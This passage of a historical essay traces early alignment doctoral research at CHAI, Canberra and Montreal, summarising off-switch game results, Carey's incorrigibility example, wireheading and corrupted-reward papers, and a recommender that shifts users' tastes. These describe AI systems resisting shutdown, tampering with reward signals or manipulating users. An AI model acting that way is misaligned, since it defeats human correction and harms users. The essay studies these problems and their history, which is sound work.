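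Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off using a more realistic model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would defer readily but choose actions badly. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Forcing it to defer more than that made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

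### Assumptions and objections

The robot in the off-switch game is already trying to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a system as a difficult open problem. The robot must also have accurate uncertainty and treat the human's decision as evidence about the value of its action. The human must decide reasonably well, and waiting for the decision must have no downside.

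The basic game also ends after one decision, and the robot's only new information is the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, because the original paper's assumptions about both were usually unrealistic.

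The main published criticism concerns mistakes by the robot's designers. If a programming error makes the robot certain that a harmful action is worth +10, it learns nothing from the human's objection and has no reason to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, works through a case of this kind.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the robot value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and the action is harmful. These cases reduce the human's expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

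Adding an off switch does not help if the faulty robot can choose to ignore it. If the designers instead program the robot to obey the switch without weighing the benefits, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. Even then, the robot may avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can. Carey concluded that the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

The objection is convincing because an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes that they have not made this kind. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had already listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. Their result still explains why a robot with the right kind of uncertainty would accept correction, but it does not show how to ensure that a real system has that uncertainty.

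Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out another objection, from MIRI. An uncertain AI may do better to learn what it needs by watching people than to let them switch it off, and once it has learned enough, it has no reason to defer. This does little harm if the AI has learned the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour people would like. It would listen to people about the colour, but their objections to the paperclips would not change its plan because, as in Carey's example, it is certain about the thing it has got wrong.

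Both objections remain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the result as depending on accurate uncertainty and on a human whose decisions are a good enough guide to the goal. But students benefited from how specific the argument had become. Carey answered the off-switch paper within a year, with a formal model that other researchers could check.

### The doctoral students

CHAI's *Our People* gives dates for 12 doctoral students who had begun by 2018. It gives no start date for Daniel Filan. He probably began in 2016, because CHAI's *Spotlights*, which seems to date from late 2017, describes him as a second-year student.

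| Student | Doctorate | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Safe interaction between people and robots |
| Jaime Fernandez Fisac | 2013–2018 | Safe robots, including collision avoidance |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Systems uncertain about their objectives |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Systems that learn how to assist a user |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Ethics and politics of machine learning |
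| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Training environments for reliable agents |
| Daniel Filan | From about 2016 | How trained models work |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Computer models of social understanding |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Robot learning and planning |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Specifying rewards |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Choosing and learning objectives |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Robustness in unforeseen conditions |
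| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Inferring and acting on people's preferences |

Lawrence Chan, whom Dragan and Russell advised, may be a fourteenth, but the roster does not list his start date. The dates cover the whole doctorate, and some students joined CHAI well after starting theirs. Sadigh, for example, graduated within about a year of the center's launch. The list also appears to omit any students at Cornell and Michigan.

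Students who started in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, before Russell announced the centre. Only Gleave, Milli, Hendrycks, Toyer and perhaps Chan could have applied to Berkeley because of CHAI. Milli was already a Berkeley undergraduate and had worked with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell on when robots should disobey orders that conflict with what people want. CHAI therefore gained three or four doctoral students from outside Berkeley in its first two admission rounds.

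About half of the students worked directly on alignment, including Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Filan, Gleave and Toyer. According to CHAI (2021), Hadfield-Menell's thesis was *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*, named after the problem in economics of getting an employee to act in an employer's interest. Others worked in neighbouring areas, and a few could have written much the same thesis elsewhere, such as Kurutach's *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*.

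Hadfield-Menell wrote a thesis openly about alignment and still became an assistant professor in a leading department, at MIT. Sadigh joined the faculty at Stanford and Fisac at Princeton. These three careers are some evidence against Critch's warning that a neglected topic could hurt a student's prospects, although Sadigh and Fisac could also present their work as robotics. All three could now supervise their own students.

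Russell advised or co-advised at least six of the 14, often with Abbeel or Dragan. Hadfield-Menell had all three as advisors. Some students also had their own funding. Hadfield-Menell held a National Science Foundation fellowship, and Gleave held one from Open Philanthropy, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Such fellowships let the centre take more students than its own grant would have supported.

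CHAI also gave students colleagues who understood their subject. It held weekly research meetings, and some projects crossed departments. For *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, an engineer, and Gates, a neuroscience student, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Griffiths on a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that uses cognitive science models of how people teach. The human chooses instructive actions, and the robot interprets them as teaching. A lone student with a sympathetic advisor would have had trouble assembling such a group.

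### Rohin Shah's change of subject

Shah began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, working on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important and joined the centre in his fourth year, which would have been 2017 or 2018. He then worked on systems that learn to assist people without knowing at first what they want, and looked for ways to specify good behaviour without writing a reward function, preferably with little human effort.

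Shah finished in 2020, after the usual six years, so changing subjects delayed him little, even though he had spent three years on something else. He did not have to apply to another university or start again. His path was close to the one Leike recommended, with safety coming last, but Shah had not planned it that way.

A student who wanted to make the same switch to alignment in 2014 would have had few places to go. Even in 2018, a student whose department had no professor willing to supervise alignment work would have had to study it in their spare time. CHAI made the switch possible for Shah, but he was already at Berkeley when it opened. Michael Dennis also came to CHAI from another field, theoretical computer science.

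In April 2018 Shah launched the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research that helped people outside Berkeley keep up with the field. It grew out of emails circulated within CHAI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

### Getting a place

CHAI could not admit doctoral students itself. Applicants had to get into a Berkeley department through ordinary admissions, competing with people who had strong records in every area of computer science, before Critch could match them with an advisor. Computer science was not the only route, since Gates entered through neuroscience and Gilbert studied machine ethics, but every route had few places.

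The centre was also mostly in one city. CHAI (2020) described itself as headquartered at Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. The 2016 grant named two professors at each of the other universities, so a student there might have found an advisor. But the weekly meetings and most of the known students were in Berkeley, and someone who could not move to California, or whom Berkeley turned down, gained much less from the launch.

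Internships helped some of these people. CHAI took its first interns in 2017, and according to its *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019), each had their own project and a doctoral student as a mentor. Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State, interned at CHAI. Interns could gain a project and contacts in the field, but they still needed an advisor at their home university who would accept the work as part of a thesis.

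The centre's research agenda was fairly narrow at first. All four possible topics in the grant announcement concerned human values or how to represent them. They included learning values from text and video and allowing for people's inconsistency. A student who doubted that value learning was the right approach might have found the centre less attractive.

Students had more freedom than the announcement suggested. Hendrycks worked on robustness and Dennis on training environments. Before coming to Berkeley, Filan had worked with Marcus Hutter in Canberra on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. At CHAI he first compared alignment with the problem of writing a contract for an employee, then studied how trained models work.

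## Canberra: theses on safe general AI under Marcus Hutter

Filan's old group in Canberra was the clearest exception outside Berkeley to the shortage. Its head, Marcus Hutter of ANU, was supervising students interested in the risks of very capable AI before CHAI existed. Jan Leike finished a doctorate there in November 2016 with a thesis on general reinforcement learning whose title does not mention safety. Tom Everitt followed in May 2018 with *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*.

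### Why the topic fitted

Hutter had studied general intelligence mathematically since 2000, so he did not need a highly capable AI system to experiment on. Students in his group could treat what such a system would do as an ordinary question about the equations.

Hutter had already advised one thesis of this kind. Shane Legg defended *Machine Super Intelligence* in June 2008 with Hutter as research advisor, according to a 2008 notice of the same title from USI, a Swiss university. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that went on to hire Leike.

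Hutter's theory centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* set out an early version. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The agent drops environments that conflict with its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is useful for proving theorems rather than building machines.

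AIXI also clearly illustrates one alignment problem. It maximises only its reward signal, so it would take control of that signal if it could. Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for such agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for a reward-maximising agent.

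### Leike's thesis

Hutter had argued that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) defines a formal measure of intelligence on which AIXI scores highest. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that this ranking depends on the agent's initial weights, and that a bad choice of weights can ruin the agent's performance.

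Leike's example is a "dogmatic prior". The agent starts out convinced that if it departs from some fixed routine, it will probably end up in a situation where it never receives reward again. A robot might believe this about leaving its chair. As long as sitting there brings a little reward, the robot stays put and never learns that its belief is false.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling avoids this trap. It picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then updates its beliefs and picks again. Because it sometimes acts on hypotheses to which it assigns low probability, it keeps testing them. Leike proved that its performance approaches that of the best possible policy. He had published much of this work with Hutter, who was evidently willing to help a student challenge Hutter's own claims.

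None of these results is a method for making AI safe. Leike wrote that the goal was to understand strong AI, not to make AI more capable, and he connected the work to safety mainly in the conclusion. He argued there that if AI threatens human existence, researchers need a formal theory of it before they can develop technical remedies. He wrote that researchers had "no idea how to solve these problems even in theory", referring to how to align strong AI with human values.

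In his acknowledgements, Leike thanked Hutter "first and foremost", for supporting his "(unusual) endeavors", spending countless hours on drafts and insisting on rigorous proofs. He thanked ANU for scholarships that let him follow his interests without restriction or money worries. MIRI enabled him to run research workshops and was one of several organisations that paid for his travel. Leike therefore had a willing supervisor who knew the mathematics, and he did not depend on that supervisor's grants. Few American students interested in alignment had both advantages. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but Leike repeated the praise in 2018, when he no longer needed Hutter's approval.

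### A thesis with safety in the title

Leike named Everitt among his fellow students. *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that tamper with their feedback, dates Everitt's thesis to May 2018. Everitt's papers from the previous two years show how directly the group was working on safety by then.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what is valuable instead of pursuing them for their own sake. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its incentive to wirehead, without requiring designers to list every action that would count as wireheading. The self-modification project that Filan worked on was also Everitt's, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) credited one of the MIRI-backed workshops as its origin. *AGI Safety Literature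 Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), from the same month as the thesis, collected references for what it called an emerging field.

A specialist in reinforcement learning could check Leike's proofs without having an opinion about superintelligence, but a thesis called *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* needed examiners who accepted that the safety of machines not yet built was a research subject. ANU required at least two examiners from outside the project. Leike's title was the less risky choice in 2016, though he may simply have been describing what was in the thesis.

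By 2018 Everitt's work had some outside recognition. IJCAI, a major AI conference, had accepted a short version of his paper on corrupted rewards, and the Australian Research Council, a public funder, had paid for part of the work. The council's grant may well have been for Hutter's wider theory, which was more conventional, rather than for safety research.

### When the reward signal is wrong

That paper was Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Three of its five authors worked at DeepMind, including Legg. They distinguished two quantities for each state s that an agent can be in. The true reward R(s) is how good the state is by the designers' standards, and the observed reward R̂(s) is the number the agent receives there. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

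R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

Where nothing has gone wrong, the two are equal. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Suppose the house has four rooms with these rewards per step:

| Room | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Living room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
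| Shower | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises observed reward tries every room, finds that the shower gives the highest reading and stays there. It cannot discover the mistake because its only reading for the shower comes from the faulty sensor there. It earns a true reward of 0 at each step, and its regret is the difference between that and the 0.9 a robot that knew the true rewards would earn in the kitchen.

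If a robot thinks faults are rare, its best guess will still be that the shower is worth 1, even if designers tell it to pursue the true reward and treat the readings only as evidence. A robot that distrusted perfect readings would choose the kitchen here but fail in a house where the kitchen had the broken sensor. Everitt and his colleagues proved that both kinds of agent can do almost as badly as possible, even when they can reach any state and stay there, most states are rewarding, and only two can be faulty. With ten states that might be faulty, the average regret can reach 0.9 on a scale where the highest reward is 1.

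Without any limit on the faults, no agent can do well in every case. Imagine a second house where each true reward is one minus the reward in the first, so that the kitchen is worth 0.1 and the shower really is worth 1. Faults in the other rooms make all four readings the same as in the first house. The robot cannot tell the houses apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two houses must then add up to 1, which means it does badly in one if it does well in the other.

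### Cross-checking and random choice

The robot needs information about the shower from somewhere else. It could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q places give false information, reports from more than 2q places are enough, because the false ones cannot form a majority. With one faulty place, the robot needs three reports. A single report is also enough if it comes from a place the designers know to be safe, such as their own laboratory. Everitt and colleagues proved that under these conditions an agent can learn the true rewards, and that the average regret of an agent pursuing them falls to zero.

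Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot meet the conditions, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. The Berkeley group's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. A person's action mostly gives the robot information about states it could soon reach, so the robot may have too few independent reports. In one example, a robot misreads the human's actions in one state, concludes that the human likes that state and never leaves it. Learning values from stories, or from a person's occasional careful evaluations, looks more promising because either can provide information about distant states.

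The proof covers errors that depend on where the robot is. It is much less useful when people's judgement is mistaken, since a person who is wrong about the shower will be wrong about it wherever the robot is.

Some agents have no second source of information. For them, the paper examines quantilisation, a method from Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of always taking the highest. In the four-room house, a threshold of 0.8 leaves the kitchen, the living room and the shower. The robot's expected true reward is then (0.9 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or about 0.57, compared with 0 for the robot that always picks the highest reading. Under the same easy conditions as before, with q faulty states out of n and a suitable threshold, average regret is at most

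1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in a thousand is faulty, this comes to about 0.06.

The researchers tested the idea on a small grid of tiles. One faulty tile gave an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

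| Agent | Goal tiles | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the faulty tile. Quantilisation did much better when there were four goal tiles, though its results varied widely between runs because an unlucky choice still put the agent on the faulty tile. With only one goal tile, the higher threshold gave little benefit. This is odd because, by the paper's definition, both thresholds leave the same two tiles, and choosing between them with equal probability would earn about 0.45.

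Quantilisation might also have helped the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than winning the race, so an agent that accepted the lower score could have chosen from many ways of winning.

### Leike's advice on supervisors

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), recorded after he had moved to DeepMind, Leike advised students to look for someone who supervises well and gives a lot of feedback, not necessarily the most famous professor, because famous professors usually have little time. He was answering a question about undergraduate degrees, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a doctorate. The advice also matches his thanks to Hutter for the many hours spent on drafts.

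In his 2016 syllabus, Leike advised undergraduates to choose a thesis by supervisor and to work on something the supervisor found interesting, because students who pursued their own ideas usually got little supervision. At most universities, following this advice would have led students away from alignment, but Leike's own supervisor, Marcus Hutter, was interested in a neighbouring subject.

By 2018 Leike also saw a shortage of supervisors across machine learning. He told Wiblin that so many senior people had left academia that few professors remained to train students, and that applications had become extremely competitive. Even a student with a conventional topic could struggle to find a place. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with machine learning doctorates but could not find enough who were also excited about safety.

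### Far from deep learning

Hutter's approach suited students who liked proofs, but it differed greatly from the neural networks that most of the field was using. Leike acknowledged in his thesis that neural networks easily outperformed practical approximations of AIXI. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" described its quantilising agent as extremely inefficient and left a practical version to others. The agent had to visit every state before choosing one, which is possible on a small grid but impractical in a video game with millions of pixels.

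Wiblin and Harris report that Leike took a postdoctoral post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he wanted to continue with theory, then decided that experiments were more valuable and moved to DeepMind after about six months. He thought theoretical work on safety was still worth doing, but harder.

Leike's work there shows that the Canberra problem also arose in practice. In a joint project with OpenAI, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot, a neural network learned to predict their preferences, and the robot learned to do a backflip by maximising the predicted reward. When people stopped giving feedback too early, the robot reached situations that the network had not seen. The network mistakenly gave high scores to strange behaviour, and the robot learned it. The observed reward no longer matched the true one, much as in the shower example. Leike's theoretical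 training evidently did not keep him out of deep learning, though he is only one case.

Hutter also recognised gaps in the theory. The summary of his 2018 grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), lists several: AIXI does not model itself reliably or explore safely, the theory covers only a single agent, and nobody understood well how to give such an agent goals aligned with human values. A student could have built a thesis on any of these. Hutter was still working on the first kind of problem in 2025, when he and Cole Wyeth wrote a paper on how the theory fails for agents that are part of their own environment, according to the computer science bibliography dblp.

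The route also depended heavily on one professor, Hutter. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* listed doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral post under 2018 but marked them as postponed. In 2019 Hutter moved to DeepMind in London, and he is now an honorary professor at ANU.

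## Montreal: a worried student and a sceptical advisor

David Krueger was already worried that AI might cause human extinction when he joined the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning. Unlike Hutter, who had studied very capable AI for years, one of Krueger's supervisors, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, at first dismissed the worry as science fiction. Krueger stayed for a doctorate under Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville, and his thesis, dated December 2021, has "AI Alignment" in its title.

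Much of what is known about the early years comes from recollections that Krueger published in 2026. Bengio gave an account in 2023. Both men were warning the public about AI when they gave these accounts, so both had reason to see the old attitudes as a mistake. Some interviews, forum comments and a grant announcement from the time mostly support the two accounts.

### Arriving in the lab

In late 2012 Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but came to think it might take only a couple of decades. In a Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, he said he had entered the field because he worried about the effects of advanced AI, "x-risk in particular", meaning the risk of human extinction.

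Few universities had deep learning groups to apply to. Hinton had just gone to Google, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, was about to go to Facebook. That left Bengio's group as probably the best at any university, and Krueger was surprised to get in.

Krueger expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing people, or had never thought about it. Most had never thought about it. He kept quiet at first. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI surpassed people, he answered that it would eat the Earth, and by his account everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

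### Sixty-six replies

The argument became public within the lab after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Krueger remembers Bengio blaming the fears on people reading too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play them down, then posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article about the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015.

Krueger remembers the article as a criticism of the letter, but it was probably Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, which attacked journalists for sensational coverage and called the letter "remarkably even-handed". Bengio, Hinton and LeCun all signed the letter, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). Bengio and his student therefore probably disagreed more about how alarmed to be than about whether anyone should study safety.

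Krueger's reply to the list is better evidence than his later memories, because he has published the text. He wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research document that came with the letter lacked urgency, probably in order to win wide support. He called for a radical shift of research towards the risks. He also quoted the document's passage on why a system pursuing a task might avoid being switched off, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took up the following year.

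The message drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Few famous professors would write that often to a master's student about a subject they thought was nonsense. The quality of the discussion is harder to judge. Krueger recalls Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. That is a poor objection, since Bostrom's case does not depend on brain size, but a single remark recalled ten years later by a frustrated opponent is weak evidence of how well Bengio argued.

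### What Bengio thought before 2019

Bengio gave better reasons in a January 2016 interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). He said that machine learning systems acquire information slowly, from millions of examples, and improve themselves only in very specialised ways. He used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity" because its systems were so limited, and he said they still were. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. He answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether people should still think about the eventual consequences of AI.

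This is a good argument against a takeover in 2016, but a commenter on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), a forum post about the interview, pointed out that it has little bearing on one in 2040. Krueger, who had spoken to Bengio about the issue several times, also commented there, probably later the same year. He reported that Bengio "has moved on this issue", and that LeCun and Andrew Ng had too. Ng had previously compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Krueger described tremendous progress in the field's attitude but doubted that it would be fast enough.

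A year later Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he had not thought about AI safety as much before the conference, and he called Stuart Russell's technical proposals "pretty inspiring". He signed the conference's principles, including one calling for assurance that highly autonomous systems share human values. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best, because he doubted that machines could learn all the values innate in people.

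In July 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded $2.4 million over four years for safety research at MILA, the Montreal machine learning institute that Bengio led. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million went to Bengio and his co-investigators at the university, and the rest to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Bengio's share matched the $400,000 a year he had said he could use productively.

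The foundation's technical advisors had reservations about parts of Bengio's plan, and the foundation expected not to renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it found unpromising. It particularly wanted his students to be free to explore their own ideas and to talk to safety researchers elsewhere. The grant is only moderate evidence that Bengio believed in the danger, since even a well-funded laboratory can use more money, but it is stronger evidence that he was willing to let students work on it.

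People at the time disagreed about what had changed Bengio's mind. In the comments on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one person recalled him being "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited the Asilomar conference. Another wrote that Krueger ran safety meetups at MILA and had played a significant part. The conference cannot be the whole explanation, because Bengio told Conn that it had helped him with a grant he was already working on. Krueger's comment about Bengio's shift also appears to predate the conference.

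Bengio later gave Krueger less credit. In an interview recorded in autumn 2023 and published by Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". He had thought the danger was so remote that there was little anyone could do about it, and that the benefits would come first.

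That year Bengio also wrote that he had thought it "a good thing that some people studied AI safety" while he carried on with his own research. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled believing that human-level AI was decades to centuries away and doubting, as many did, that anyone could design safety mechanisms for it so early. This closely matches Krueger's recollection that by about 2016 Bengio considered the concern valid and was glad for a few people to study it, but thought other problems were more pressing.

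However, Bengio was describing his views around 2019, after he had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, so his account shows how long the attitude lasted but gives little evidence of when it began. He may also have remembered himself as more sceptical than he was. He told Obsolete that even five years earlier he might have said people would simply build AI to do what they wanted, but in January 2017 he had called getting computers to follow human values a hard question.

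### Why Russell did not persuade deep learning researchers

Russell had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013. Krueger hoped this would settle the matter, because nobody could still say that only philosophers and film fans were worried. He recalls that colleagues instead dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI".

The label refers to an approach in which programmers write down facts and rules as symbols and the machine reasons with them. Such a program might contain many correct statements about cats but be unable to find a cat in a photograph, because nothing connects the word "cat" to a pattern of pixels. Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, calls this the symbol grounding problem and describes deep learning as a promising answer. A deep network learns from examples which combinations of pixels matter, so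 nobody has to write the rules.

Deep learning researchers also had reason to distrust the wider field's judgement. They had reportedly struggled for years to publish work on neural networks, and the first lecture Krueger heard on the subject, in 2009, ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks did not work. After 2012 the deep learning researchers turned out to be right. They had ignored the field's leading figures on neural networks, so they were unlikely to defer to Russell on extinction because he had written its main textbook. His reputation protected a student at Berkeley, but in a deep learning laboratory it may even have counted against the idea that AI could cause extinction.

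The dismissal was unfair to Russell. His group was studying how machines could learn preferences from behaviour, which is machine learning, and his argument about badly chosen objectives applies to neural networks as much as to logical programs. Krueger suspects another motive: deep learning had only just begun to succeed, and its pioneers did not want to hear that success might be dangerous. Bengio gave this some support when he admitted to Obsolete that he and many others "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable".

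It is uncertain how common the GOFAI dismissal was, since the claim rests on Krueger's memory. Bengio does not fit the claim well. He told Knight in 2016 that the field needed to combine reasoning and logic with deep learning, and within a year he was praising Russell's proposals. But most deep learning professors were not at Asilomar, and reading about Russell in the press is different from hearing him in person at a small meeting.

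### Safety questions and ordinary papers

Krueger's doctorate was a thesis by articles, in which the student combines several papers with an introduction and commentary. His four papers were all recognisably deep learning research. Krueger wrote that he had not chosen them mainly to reduce the risk of extinction, though in retrospect he believed that all four probably made some progress on alignment.

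Two of them nevertheless grew out of a safety problem. In earlier work on what he called active reinforcement learning, Krueger considered an agent that can see its reward only if a person spends time judging what it did. People may find it easier to score situations as they arise than to write a correct reward for every possible situation in advance, but their time is limited, so the agent has to decide when asking is worth it.

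Suppose action A gives 5 points a turn, while action B either always gives 0 or always gives 8, with equal probability, and observing B's reward deducts 6 points. An agent with ten turns left can take A every time and earn 50. If it tries B once and observes its reward, it can then choose the better action for the other nine turns, for an expected total of 4 − 6 + 9 × 6.5 = 56.5. With only two turns left, trying B and observing its reward gives an expected total of 4.5, while taking A twice gives 10, so the agent should take A both times.

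The agent needs an estimate of its own uncertainty to make this choice. Krueger's method worked in small environments, where a program can list every situation. He wanted to extend it to neural networks, but ordinary networks are known to be overconfident. *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, the first of the two papers, trains one network to generate many plausible sets of weights for another. If these networks disagree about a case, the system is uncertain and could query a person.

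The method worked poorly when the plausible weights fell into several separate clusters, which is usually the case because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Neural Autoregressive Flows*, the second paper, describes a more flexible way to represent such distributions. A reviewer could judge either paper without knowing that it had started from a question about supervising AI.

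A third paper, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, had 11 authors, including Krueger, Courville and Bengio. Other researchers had shown that a network can learn completely random labels for images, which it can only do by memorising them. The Montreal group compared training on real and random data and found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later. Stopping training early can therefore help when some labels are wrong.

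### Learning the wrong rule

The fourth paper, on a method called risk extrapolation, appeared after 2018 and has the clearest connection to alignment. A network can learn the wrong rule in training, as did the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. The paper tests this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the network has to sort into low and high. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that looks only at shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time.

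Colour predicts the label better than shape during training. It is right 80 percent of the time in one set of examples and 90 percent in another. In the test it is right only 10 percent of the time, so an ordinary program that has learned to use colour does very badly.

Risk extrapolation penalises a program for doing better on one training set than on the other. If R₁ and R₂ are its error rates, the program minimises

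R₁ + R₂ + β Var(R₁, R₂)

where Var is the variance of the two rates and β sets the size of the penalty. The colour rule has errors of 0.2 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.0025, so its total is 0.3 + 0.0025β. The shape rule has an error of 0.25 on both sets and no variance, for a total of 0.5. Once β is above 80, the program does better to use shape. (The paper uses a smoother measure of error, but the principle is the same.)

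| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, a rival method | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The new method scored 16 points lower than ordinary training on the training data, but more than 50 points higher on the test. On a suite of standard benchmarks, the two did about equally well, and the new method performed poorly when some sets of examples were noisier than others. It also needs training sets that differ in a useful way. If colour had been equally reliable in both sets, the penalty would have been zero and the program would have kept using colour.

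### How the thesis joined them

The introduction to the thesis openly makes the case for alignment. Nearly 40 of its 50 pages deal with extinction risk, alignment and how the four papers might help. Its main claim is that high benchmark scores are often good evidence of a system's capabilities but not of its alignment. The digits program is a simple example, because its 87 percent accuracy in training did not show which rule it had learned.

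Krueger also summarised three papers that were motivated directly by safety but are not among the thesis's articles. In one, Krueger, Leike and others at DeepMind proposed training AI systems on rewards learned from human feedback. Krueger was proudest of its argument that even a perfect method would not justify using a powerful system until people had good grounds to trust it. Another was about whether a content recommender would learn to change its users' tastes to make them easier to please. In simple tests, even some algorithms that appeared to optimise only for immediate reward did so.

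The third, with Critch, argued that making each AI obey its own user would not be enough. Krueger imagined everyone waking up a million times more intelligent. They would have perfectly loyal intelligence at their disposal, but they could also quickly find ways around the institutions that keep them from destroying one another.

In a traditional thesis on one question, Krueger would have had to choose between alignment and conventional deep learning. A thesis by articles let him publish papers that any machine learning conference could assess, then explain at the end of the thesis why he cared about them. He evidently knew that respectable papers could also help a career, since he listed building "career capital" among the reasons a person worried about extinction might choose a research topic.

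### Supervision by people who did not share the worry

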